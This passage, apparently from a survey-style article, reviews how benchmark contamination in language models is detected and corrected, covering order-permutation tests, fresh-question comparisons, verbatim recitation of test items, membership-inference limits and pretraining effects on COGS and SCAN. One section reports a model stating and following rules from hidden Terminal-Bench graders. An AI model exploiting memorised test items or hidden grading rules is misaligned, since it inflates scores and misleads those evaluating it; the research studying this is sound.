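If the published order beats all 99 shuffles, p is 1/100, or 0.01. This is the chance that an order with no special status would come first among 100. If four shuffles do better, p is 0.05.

This version needs a great many shuffles to produce very small p-values, so Oren and colleagues also divide the file into blocks of neighbouring items and shuffle only within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order, then test whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

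To check the method, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens. The training data included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The method detected every set that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. The researchers also applied it to four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

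The test does not need a collection of unseen texts for comparison, which removes the main source of false alarms in likelihood methods. It assumes that the items are exchangeable, that is, that every order was equally likely before publication. Oren and colleagues could guarantee this for their planted test sets by shuffling them first. But a real benchmark may sort its items by topic or difficulty, or group several questions about one paragraph, and a model can assign such an order a higher probability than shuffled ones even if it never trained on the benchmark.

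This matters for *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every model it tested except the Gemma base model. The flagged benchmarks included XQuAD, which has several questions for each paragraph. If the shuffling separated questions about the same paragraph, the published order would have scored higher even in a model that had never seen the benchmark. The result for the Gemma base model counts against this explanation, because the published order should have scored higher in that model too.

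The order test can also easily miss contamination. Developers usually shuffle the examples in a fine-tuning set, which destroys the original order, and items copied individually onto different web pages have no order to detect. The test also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Scores on new questions

Another approach is to compare models' scores on an existing test with their scores on new, similar problems. For GSM1k, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people write about 1,200 new problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. The final version of their study, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, reports that some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's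 text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause.

Small drops are weak evidence of contamination, even with this many problems. If a model's true accuracy on both sets is 80%, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so gaps of up to 3 points could be due to chance. The new problems may also be slightly harder, which would lower scores even without contamination.

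ConStat, by Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), corrects for differences in difficulty by using other models as a reference. Suppose models that score 60% on a new set of questions typically score 64% on the original benchmark. If the model being tested scores 60% on the new set but 76% on the original, its estimated inflation is 12 points, not the full 16-point difference. The result depends on the reference models, so if they all trained on the original benchmark too, the method will treat their inflated scores as normal.

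These methods measure score inflation, which is mainly what leaderboard readers want to know. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) point out in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* that they do not measure the share of items a model has seen. If a model gains equally on old and new questions, as the models in the MuSR experiments nearly did, comparing its scores on the two will show almost no difference.

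A test can instead withhold information that a model needs to solve the problem. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 60% of the text of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. On problems published after its release, it reproduced none of the missing text.

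A model can sometimes guess the end of a formulaic problem, but guessing is unlikely to explain so many exact matches, because Llama scored low and Qwen failed on new problems. The finding also cast doubt on reports that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's mathematics even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues suggest that this training worked partly by bringing out memorized answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement.

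### Writing out the test

In *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023), Golchin and Surdeanu used completion to look for contamination. They gave a model the name of a dataset, the part it came from (such as the test set) and the beginning of an item, then asked it to finish the item exactly. They compared the result with what the model wrote when the prompt did not name the dataset. If naming the dataset brings the completion much closer to the original, the model probably associates that text with the dataset. But a model that saw the item in training may fail because it refuses or misunderstands the instruction, and the beginning of an item may be enough to guess the rest.

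The continuation method in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a prompt that contains no part of the items being searched for. The researchers show a base model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answers. A base model will normally make up more questions in the same format. The researchers search this additional text for other items from the same test set, ignoring any that were in the prompt.

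Under this criterion, an item counts as leaked only if the model writes the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together. Capitalization and spacing may differ, but paraphrases don't count. For HumanEval, the model must reproduce the full task description and the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program doesn't count.

These are the shares of test items that four base models wrote out in full:

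| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| MATH-500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

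ERNIE often continued with more test items, in the order of the test file. After one OpenBookQA question, 14 of the next 15 items it wrote were complete matches. Both ERNIE and MiMo also reproduced a HumanEval task with its original misspelling, "examble". Such matches are very hard to explain unless the models were exposed to the test, but they do not show whether the developers included it knowingly.

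WinoGrande is an exception because it consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, the first sentence says that the better surgeon got the "harder" cases, and the second says that the worse surgeon got the "easier" cases. A model that has just read one sentence can write the other without having seen it before, which probably explains why all four models have similar rates.

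The strict rule undercounts leakage. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval but stores different solutions for many of them. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but the rule counted only 6.1% of the items as leaked. The output limit also varied, from 256 tokens for MMLU to 4,096 for GPQA, so a model could reproduce more text on some tests than on others.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* notes that a result of zero does not show that the training data were clean, because a model may have seen an item too rarely to recite it, or in another form. The method works best for tests that the model saw as a complete file. MATH-500 is a selection from a larger collection, so a model that learned the whole collection in order might continue with problems that are not in MATH-500, which the method would not count.

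### Counting leaked items as wrong

The study also recalculates each model's score with every leaked item marked as wrong:

Anti-Hack score = correct answers on items that did not leak / all items

These are the averages over 20 benchmarks:

| Base model | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
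| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last and MiMo from second to third. WinoGrande accounts for about a third of the small losses for DeepSeek and Hy3, but its matches are not evidence of leakage.

The Anti-Hack score is deliberately severe. It gives a model no credit for leaked items, even those the model could have solved anyway, so it does not estimate what the model would have scored without exposure. Since 80.1% of GSM8K leaked from ERNIE, its highest possible Anti-Hack score on that test was 19.9%. It scored 17.2%, so it solved about 87% of the items it had not recited. The other three models scored between 72% and 85% on the full test, so this result gives no reason to think ERNIE is worse at arithmetic than they are. However, some of the items ERNIE did not recite may also have been in its training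 data.

On GPQA, the same calculation does suggest substantial inflation. ERNIE solved about 76% of the items it recited but only 50% of the others, close to the other models' scores of 48% to 51%. If the recited items were no easier than the rest, exposure raised its total score from about 50% to 59%.

### Hidden rules on Terminal-Bench

A model can also reveal that it knows how a test is graded. Terminal-Bench gives agents command-line tasks and checks the results with tests that the agents cannot see. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (2026), Joachim Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from these hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions, in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict one of the rules, K3.1 still followed the old rule.

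*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a smaller replication with one attempt per task. While the models worked on 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included apparent hidden rules on nine tasks and K3's on one. If the two models were equally likely to do this, chance would produce a difference this large only about once or twice in 100 experiments. When the researchers prompted the models to list the instructions they had received, K3.1 Pro's output included such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3's on six.

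One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, but the instructions give no vocal ranges. K3.1 Pro listed the range for each of the four voices exactly as the hidden test requires. Music textbooks give standard ranges for these voices, so a well-informed model might supply them without having seen the test, which weakens this example as evidence of contamination. An automatic judge also decided which statements counted as hidden rules, and it may have counted other sensible guesses.

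The edited task is better evidence, since a model that was only guessing should give up its guess when the file contradicts it. But it does not show whether the model learned from Terminal-Bench itself or from training tasks with very similar rules. Both studies are recent preprints, and independent researchers need to confirm the result.

### Detectors on models with known training data

The best way to judge a detector is to apply it where the correct answer is known. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) did this in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* with three methods that are applied to whole datasets. Across 25 models, only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct.

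One of these methods, LLM Dataset Inference, tests whether a model was trained on a suspect dataset by combining several likelihood scores and comparing the results with those for a dataset outside the training data. When Zarzecki and colleagues tested it on Pythia models, whose training corpus is public, using random held-out portions of the same sources for comparison, 28 of 32 results were correct. On OLMo 2, the method correctly flagged the training questions of GSM8K. But it also flagged those of MMLU and DROP, a reading test, which the researchers count as absent from the model's training data, probably because the training and test questions of these benchmarks differ in style or difficulty.

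The false alarms for MMLU are somewhat doubtful because some of the MMLU material counted as unseen may have been in OLMo 2's pretraining data. That data drew heavily on DCLM-baseline, where Xu and colleagues had found copies of many MMLU test questions.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference avoids the need for unseen data by training a small model to write a comparison set. With 2,000 texts per dataset, the artificial texts were so easy to recognise that only 12 of 32 results on the Pythia models were correct. This rose to 23 when the comparison texts came from a generator trained on far more data, but most benchmarks are too small to provide that much data.

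The remaining method, CoDeC, places other items from the same dataset before each item and checks whether they help the model predict it. They normally help if the model was not trained on the dataset, because they show its format and vocabulary. If it was, they add little and can even make the item harder to predict. The contamination score is the share of items that become harder to predict. This score distinguished large training corpora from benchmarks used only to evaluate the models, but it could not distinguish the training and test portions of a single dataset, which is often the distinction that matters.

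The overall figure of 60% is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the correct results were answers of "not trained on this". In the OLMo 2 experiment, a rule that always gave that answer would have been right in 15 of the 18 cases, while the three methods were right in 12, 13 and 9.

### Reasoning models hide the traces

Contamination is also harder to detect in current reasoning models because auditors may have a benchmark's questions and answers, but the worked solutions used in training are usually secret. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors under these conditions. They trained models on half of the questions from each of six benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model, then checked whether the detectors could distinguish this half from the other.

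Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored an average of 8.8 points higher after contaminated fine-tuning than after clean fine-tuning. Min-K% and similar methods detected the contamination moderately well, with AUCs of around 73%. The best detector, LiRA, reached 89%, but it compares the model with a reference model and assumes that the auditor has data similar to the training data.

The researchers then continued training with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on clean questions. LiRA's AUC fell to 80%, and after 156 steps the simpler likelihood methods were close to guessing. The contaminated model still scored 5.0 points higher than a model that had gone through the same two stages with only clean data.

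Wang and colleagues trace this effect to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much a single update can change the model. Their analysis suggests that clipping lets the probabilities of answers to unseen questions catch up with those for seen ones. In an experiment, GRPO lowered the AUC of a simple likelihood detector by 14.2 points with clipping and by 2.2 points without it. Many reinforcement learning methods use clipping, so the effect may not be limited to GRPO.

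Detection was even harder when the contamination happened in the final stage of training. The researchers fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on half of the test questions, with worked solutions. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but the average AUC across the four models was only about 58% for Min-K%, 56% for Min-K%++ and 60% for LiRA. The models had also become more confident on the unseen half, so detectors had little difference to find. Results for single benchmarks are very uncertain, since AIME has only 15 questions in each half, but the pattern is similar across the larger ones.

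Other kinds of post-training may hide contamination less. Lau and colleagues found that fine-tuning on instructions or preferences barely changed how well they could detect pretraining data, except in one OLMo model. They did not test reinforcement learning with clipping, and they looked for whole pretraining datasets, not test questions added at a later stage.

### Auditing models without probabilities

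Lau and colleagues' method resembles CoDeC but needs only the model's output, so an auditor can use it when a service does not reveal probabilities. The model predicts the next token of a text twice, once with similar texts from the same dataset in front and once without, and the method records whether the added texts turn a wrong prediction into a right one or the reverse. Only about 10% of positions change. To save queries, the method tests 16 positions per text, chosen among words that also occur in the added texts.

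The method reached an AUC of 95.2% on the 11 base models with known training data, nearly the same as CoDeC's 96.1%. But all the unseen datasets were newer than the models' training data, so the method may partly have detected how old the datasets were instead of whether the models had trained on them, as its developers acknowledge.

The method did not work well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the correct token at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, texts that they had very probably seen scored about the same as texts from 2026. Better models also leave less to measure, because additional context can rarely improve predictions when a model already predicts nearly every token correctly.

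### What a negative result is worth

A detector that finds nothing may simply have had too few items to work with. Shihab and colleagues show how the required number depends on the share of items that the model has seen, α, and on how strongly the detector reacts to a seen item. They measure this reaction, e, as the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. To detect contamination 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs roughly

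m = (2.486 / (α · e))²

items. Suppose e is 0.5, which corresponds to an AUC of about 64% if the scores follow a bell curve. If the model has seen every item, 25 items are enough. If it has seen 10% of them, the auditor needs about 2,500, more than many benchmarks contain. With all 1,319 GSM8K problems, the smallest share that the auditor could reliably detect is about 14%, and with the 30 problems of one year's AIME it is about 91%.

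These numbers are only a rough guide. When Shihab and colleagues tested the formula on nine detectors that had passed their checks, its recommended number of items was wrong for all nine, because its approximations fail for small samples. Simulating the planned audit gave safer estimates. But both approaches require examples that were certainly in the model's training data and comparable ones that were not, which an outsider rarely has for a commercial model.

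### Why a positive result may not be proof

Jie Zhang, Das and colleagues make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2025). Membership inference methods use a model's behaviour to decide whether a text was in its training data. Measuring how often such a method raises a false alarm would require applying it to the same model trained without that text. Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model, so they use other texts for comparison instead, and can never be sure that these differ from the suspect text only in being absent from the training data.

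The objection applies to Min-K%, to dataset inference and to any comparison between a benchmark and newer questions. It is weaker when the comparison relies on random ordering. If the publisher of a benchmark chose its order at random, the order test can use the other possible orders to estimate what a clean model would do, so it needs no substitute texts. Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim reproduction of a long text as evidence, because a model is extremely unlikely to produce it without having seen it. ERNIE's recitation of HumanEval solutions meets this standard much better than a high likelihood score does, but its matches on WinoGrande do not meet it at all.

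## Is a controlled shift still controlled after pretraining on unknown data?

The designer of a benchmark controls how its test set differs from its training set. If a model trains only on that training set, the designer knows the whole shift. But a pretrained model has also been trained on a corpus that the designer did not choose and often cannot inspect. That corpus may already contain the long, altered or hard cases that the training set leaves out.

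If w is the benchmark's share of everything the model trains on, the full training distribution is a mixture:

p_all(x) = w · p_bench(x) + (1 − w) · p_pre(x)

The designer makes p_bench(x) zero for the kind of input in the test. The intended shift exists only if p_pre(x) is also zero, which is unlikely in a large corpus. In a corpus of 1 trillion tokens with an average of 20 tokens per sentence, a type of sentence that makes up one in ten million sentences occurs about 5,000 times. Unless somebody checks the corpus, we can only assume that the shift exists.

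### Replacing the hedgehog

COGS, in which models translate sentences into logical formulas, depends on this kind of control. The word "hedgehog" occurs in only one training sentence, as part of the subject, while the generalisation set uses it as part of the object, in sentences such as "The cat saw the hedgehog". Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, point out that pretraining breaks this design in two ways. The pretraining data probably contain the word as an object, and they certainly contain it more than once.

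They compare the problem to a 1958 experiment in which people had to form the plural of an invented word, "wug". If the word had been "slug", a correct answer would have proved little, because people could have remembered hearing "slugs".

Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the controlled words in COGS and fine-tuned T5, a transformer pretrained on 1 trillion tokens of mostly English web text. In one version, the new words were letter strings such as "bahufowu", which a search of the pretraining corpus did not find. In the other, they were new tokens, each with an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network) that had played no part in pretraining. They also tested the new words in the same role as in the training sentence:

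| Controlled words | Whole generalisation set | Words in a new role only | Words in a familiar role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 83.3% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| New letter strings (four kinds) | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New embeddings, random starting values | 32.3% | 36.8% | 79.3% |
| New embeddings, two other starting values | 6% | 7% | 38–40% |

The letter strings lowered the overall score by 14 to 19 percentage points, which Kim and colleagues attribute to uncontrolled exposure during pretraining. But T5 did no worse with the strings in a new role than in the familiar one. Pretraining seems to have helped mainly by making the real words familiar, rather than by showing them in the withheld role. That familiarity still defeats the design of COGS, which is supposed to limit each word to one training sentence. In the original COGS study, Kim and Linzen found that using 100 training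 sentences per word instead of one significantly improved generalisation to new roles.

With the new embeddings, the score fell by at least 51 points, and the new role was much harder than the familiar one. But this fall is a poor measure of inflation. A smaller T5 with new embeddings scored 74.9% without pretraining and 27.9% when fully pretrained. Removing an unfair advantage should not leave a pretrained model far behind one without pretraining, so the new embeddings must have caused an additional problem. Perhaps a pretrained network has adapted to its existing embeddings and works poorly with new ones.

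### Models without pretraining as a control

If strange words made the task harder for every model, they would also hurt models trained from scratch. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, checked this on COGS and on a version of SCAN that withholds most combinations of "turn left". They used two kinds of letter strings, one random and one that alternates consonants and vowels:

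| Model | Pretrained? | COGS, original words | COGS, new strings | SCAN, original words | SCAN, new strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | yes | 82.9% | 48.0–50.0% | 70.3% | 17.7–20.0% |
| BART | yes | 78.6% | 33.5–44.5% | 63.1% | 23.9–37.7% |
| Transformer | no | 56.1% | 56.6–57.6% | 64.8% | 60.4–61.9% |
| Recurrent network | no | 21.3% | 22.3–22.6% | 61.1% | 59.0–69.4% |

Both pretrained models scored much lower after the replacement. The two trained from scratch hardly changed, since "hedgehog" is as meaningless to them before training as "bahufowu". T5 beat the plain transformer by 27 points on the original COGS but lost to it by about 8 with the new strings.

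This is strong evidence that familiar words raised pretrained models' scores, but it does not prove that the models had seen the withheld combinations. Some of the drop in scores may occur because T5 splits a string like "bahufowu" into several tokens and has to reproduce all of them in order, whereas a model trained from scratch can have a single token for it.

One of the models without pretraining was also an exception. Neural-BTG, which was built for such tasks, fell from 79.0% to 69.0% on a random split of GeoQuery, a set of questions about American geography, when the strings alternated consonants and vowels. T5 lost only about 3 points on the same split. Many of the replaced words in a random split probably occur in several training questions, which gives a pretrained model more chances to learn them.

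### Pretraining on German, code and proteins

If leaked English vocabulary were the whole benefit of pretraining, a model pretrained on other material should gain nothing. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, had already tested this. The table shows scores on COGS and on a SCAN split whose training set contains "jump" only as a command on its own:

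| Network and pretraining data | COGS | SCAN, "jump" in new commands |
|---|---|---|
| T5, no pretraining | 32.3% | 0.0% |
| T5, mostly English | 83.3% | 93.6% |
| T5, 101 languages, under 5% English | 83.4% | 9.7% |
| T5, mostly program code | 82.6% | 5.2% |
| T5, protein sequences | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Translation network, no pretraining | 62.7% | 2.9% |
| Translation network, German to French | 83.4% | 62.7% |

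The German–French model gained 21 points on COGS without any English in its pretraining data, so pretraining must teach something more general than English words and their uses. This model is the clearest case, because the multilingual model was pretrained on some English and the code model on some natural language. Pretraining on protein sequences, however, lowered the COGS score.

Four models with nearly the same COGS score may still differ in how much they relied on English. About 86% of the examples in the generalisation set put known words in new roles, and the rest use new sentence structures. The English T5 solved 96.3% of the first group and 5.3% of the second, so a score of 83% is close to what a model can reach without handling new structures. T5's gain of 51 points also exaggerates the value of pretraining, because large networks train badly from scratch on small datasets. A T5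 with 3 billion parameters scored 15.5% without pretraining.

Exposure to the English word during pretraining seems neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well on the "jump" split. The English T5 did far better than the multilingual and code versions, as expected if knowing the word helps. But the German–French model reached 62.7% without English pretraining, while Sun, Williams and Hupkes measured 0.4% for BART, which was pretrained on plenty of English.

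Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) complicate Orhan's result for code. They pretrained models with code in the corpus and tested them on COGS, two other tests of compositional generalisation and a broad set of unrelated tasks. Code noticeably helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

Some pretraining may also make the test fairer. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, examined a COGS task on which current models make no progress. They argue that the training sentences leave the intended rule ambiguous or even contradict it, and that pretraining can settle the ambiguity without defeating the purpose of the test. If they are right, a pretraining corpus with no relevant information would not be ideal either.

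Kim and colleagues also reject the argument that control during fine-tuning is enough because translating sentences into logical formulas is a new task for the model. They reply that the test would then measure whether a model can adapt to a task when certain words shift between training and test. COGS was meant to measure whether someone who understands "X saw Y" can work out "Y saw X" without having encountered it, which it can't do if the model has already been trained on text that contains "Y saw X".

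### Long texts in the corpus

Length is harder to control than vocabulary because an experimenter cannot replace long sentences with invented ones. Kim and colleagues explain that restoring COGS's limit on nesting would require removing every sentence with three or more nested phrases from the pretraining data and training the model again. They think that nesting of depth six or more may be too rare to occur in the corpus, but call this speculative.

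So far, though, long sentences in the pretraining corpus have helped little on these tests. Versions of T5 larger than the one in the table solved less than 1% of the COGS items with new structures. In Orhan's experiments, English pretraining raised T5's score on SCAN's length split only from 7.5% to 13.5%. This is probably because web text contains long English sentences but hardly any of the long COGS formulas or SCAN action sequences that the model has to write.

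Training on long items of the right kind has a much larger effect. *ReCOGS* (2023) reports that adding training items made by joining several COGS examples greatly improved the performance of both recurrent networks and transformers on new structures. Joining examples makes the sequence longer without making any sentence more deeply nested, so some of the apparent failure on new structures was due to unfamiliar lengths.

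Developers of current models can provide such exposure on purpose. The Olmo team trained on long documents, and anyone can generate retrieval exercises like those in RULER. A model trained on such exercises may find planted facts very reliably in a text of 128,000 tokens. This would not show that the model transferred a skill from short texts to long ones, and it may not predict performance on other long-text tasks, such as finding contradictions between documents.

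A length split no longer tests whether a model generalizes to longer examples if the model has already trained on long examples of the task. A long-context test is less affected because it does not depend on the test examples being longer than the training examples.

### Templates and generators for altered items

Researchers often publish the templates or programs that produce their altered items so others can repeat the test. A developer can use the same templates to generate any number of training problems without copying any test items. For a model trained on these problems, the altered set is an i.i.d. test, and a high score may reflect only the shallow generalisation seen in the MuSR experiments.

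*GDPevo* (2026) tests whether agents improve with experience on business tasks, using training and test tasks that are deliberately related. Each of its 24 groups has five training tasks and five test tasks in the same business environment. It spreads individual rules over the training tasks and combines them in new ways in the test tasks. If a training task demonstrated a whole test procedure, an agent could improve by reusing it as a template. If the tasks had nothing in common, a lack of improvement would only show that there was nothing to transfer.

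Comparing one agent's scores with and without such experience also holds its pretraining constant. Pretraining can still affect the difference between the scores, because an agent that already knew the rules would have little left to learn.

### Hard sets without the exposed items

Contamination affects adversarial filtering while the test is being built. If the filter model was trained on an item and memorized the answer, it no longer fails the item, so the item does not enter the hard set.

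Suppose a filter model would solve 600 of 1,000 items without having seen any of them, but its pretraining data contains 400 of the items, chosen at random. Without exposure it would have failed 160 of those 400, but memory lets it solve 100 of them. It now fails 300 items instead of 400, so the filtered set is missing a quarter of the items that are truly hard for it. On the web, exposure is not random, so the missing items will tend to be the ones people quote most often.

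Now suppose a second model has exactly the same ability but has seen a different random 400 items. Both models score 70% on the full test. The second model has seen about 120 of the 300 items in the hard set and remembers the answers to the same proportion of them, so it gets 75 right. It scores 25% on the hard set and the filter model scores 0%, although neither is better. This adds to the disadvantage that a filter model already has because the set consists of its own mistakes.

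### Reading original and altered scores together

Comparing scores on original and altered items seems to offer a way around hidden training data, but the result depends on how much of the benefit of exposure carries over to the altered items. The inflation is again s · g, the share of items seen times the gain on them. Let a be the model's true ability, c the fraction of the gain that carries over, and d the added difficulty of the altered items. Then:

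original score = a + s · g

altered score = a + c · s · g − d

gap = (1 − c) · s · g + d

If a model with a true ability of 60% has seen 40% of the test items, its accuracy on those items might rise by 25 points. If half of this gain carries over to the altered versions, and these are no harder than the originals, the model scores 60 + 0.4 × 25 = 70% on the original items and 60 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 65% on the altered ones. The 5-point gap is only half of the 10 points that exposure added to the original score.

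The same two scores fit very different models:

| True ability | Inflation of original score | Fraction carried over | Added difficulty | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 points | – | 5 points | 70% | 65% |
| 65% | 5 points | none | 0 points | 70% | 65% |
| 60% | 10 points | half | 0 points | 70% | 65% |
| 50% | 20 points | three quarters | 0 points | 70% | 65% |

The gap equals the inflation if nothing carries over and the altered items are exactly as hard as the originals. Otherwise the two match only if the added difficulty d happens to equal the gain that carries over, c · s · g. Experiments have found very different values for c. Rewording removed almost the entire advantage of small models that had memorised the MATH test, while in LeakScale nearly all of the gain remained after paraphrasing.

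Altered items can also fail to correct a ranking. A clean model with a true ability of 66% scores 66% on both versions. The contaminated model from the example scores 70% on the original items and 65% on the altered ones, so the clean model ranks first only on the altered items. If three quarters of the gain from contamination carried over to the altered items instead of half, the contaminated model would score 67.5% on them and still rank first.

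These are the main patterns and their limits:

| Original score | Altered score | Reasonable conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | The model can solve this family of items and is not just reciting old answers. | It may have trained on the templates or on similar items, and may do worse on related tasks. |
| high | much lower | The original score is a poor guide to performance on the altered items. | The cause may be memory, harder items or wrong answer keys. |
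| low | low | Any exposure has not helped much. | The model may lack the ability, or it may have trouble with the format. |
| lower | higher | Memory of the original items does not explain the result. | The altered items may be easier, the original keys may contain errors, or the model may have trained on the generator. |

The first pattern is the easiest to over-interpret, because it would appear both in a model that generalises well and in one whose developers trained it thoroughly on the published generator.

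### Training on the test task

A developer can prepare a model for a benchmark without using any of the benchmark's items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It includes adding instructions or multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data, and choosing the mixture of pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. They do not consider this malpractice, as they do contamination.

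They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices. To allow for differences in size and training length, they estimated the computation C that went into each model and fitted its accuracy A with the formula

A = α · max(0, log C − c₀) + θ · N + r

Here r is the accuracy from guessing, c₀ is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and α is the rate of improvement from there. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

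The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on both tests, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scores still rose steadily with computation, so fine-tuning had not simply made all the models equal.

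Changing the question format provided further evidence that the newer models' advantage on MMLU did not come from memorised items. Newer models had no significant advantage on the standard versions of HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, which measure which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. When the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. When they presented MMLU in the continuation format, the newer models' lead disappeared. Memory of the questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple-choice tests.

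The study shows that a 19-point difference between groups of models can come almost entirely from preparation for a type of task, and a search for copied test items would not find this preparation. All of these models are now old, however, and the study does not show that progress since then has the same cause.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same task-specific training before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer and shows which model does best after that training. But it cannot restore a controlled shift, because every model has then been trained on the task.

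### If everything is in the training data

One objection is that the loss of control hardly matters, because a model trained on long documents, altered problems, hard questions and everything else users ask for does not need to generalise beyond its training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues come close to this view when they treat training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained this way were better prepared. The organisers did not forbid it, and athletes came to consider it an excellent way to prepare.

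The objection is right about requests that closely resemble the training data. Someone who needs help with primary-school arithmetic has little reason to care whether the model learned it from a few examples or from a million. For that purpose, a fresh random sample of users' requests is a better test than a length split.

But a benchmark covers only a small part of what people ask models to do, and the gains from training on it may not extend to the rest. Users also have private documents, software released after training ended, and unusual combinations of requirements. Suppose that requests draw on 200 distinct skills. A developer could include training examples of all 19,900 pairs of skills. But there are about 2.5 billion combinations of five, so a model that handles most of these must be combining skills in ways it was never shown.

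Runners at the Olympics also knew the altitude in advance, while nobody can list all the conditions in which people will use a language model. Measuring how a model performs in conditions its developers did not foresee requires test cases that are known to be missing from its training data.

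## How can evaluation sets be kept clean, or scores corrected?

Each remedy for contamination stops only some of the ways in which a model can come by an answer. Angulo and colleagues therefore distinguish types of contamination by the remedies that fail against them. Four of their five types arise in training:

| Type | What the model learned from | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | the test item, in any wording or language | a copy of GSM8K in a web crawl | keep the items private, or remove copies from the training data |
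| Derivative | the document behind the item | the published case report that a medical question draws on | write items that require several sources |
| Temporal | the later outcome | a question about which gene causes a disease, for a model trained after the discovery | ask about matters still open when training ended |
| Distributional | the general pattern | many word problems with the same structure | alter the items or generate new ones |

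The fifth type is acquired contamination, in which a model obtains answers during the test. Evaluators therefore have to control what the model can access and check what it did.

A private test set prevents only direct contamination. If a hospital writes 200 questions from published case reports and never releases them, a model can still have trained on every one of the reports. Keeping a test set private also wouldn't keep many semantic duplicates out of training data. The function for the volume of a sphere in Olmo 3's training data would probably have been there even if MBPP had stayed private, so it counts as distributional contamination. A paraphrase made from a test item counts as direct contamination, because keeping the test private would have prevented it.

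Distributional contamination has the least clear boundary. Practicing on similar problems is a normal way to learn, and it counts as contamination only if the test is meant to measure how a model handles unfamiliar problems.

### Removing test items from training data

Only the developer can remove test items from a training corpus. The usual filters compare wording, so they miss most semantic duplicates. Filters that compare meaning catch more but may delete too much useful text, as Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). They add that developers usually filter only once, so test items can return through further pretraining or through text that a contaminated model has written.

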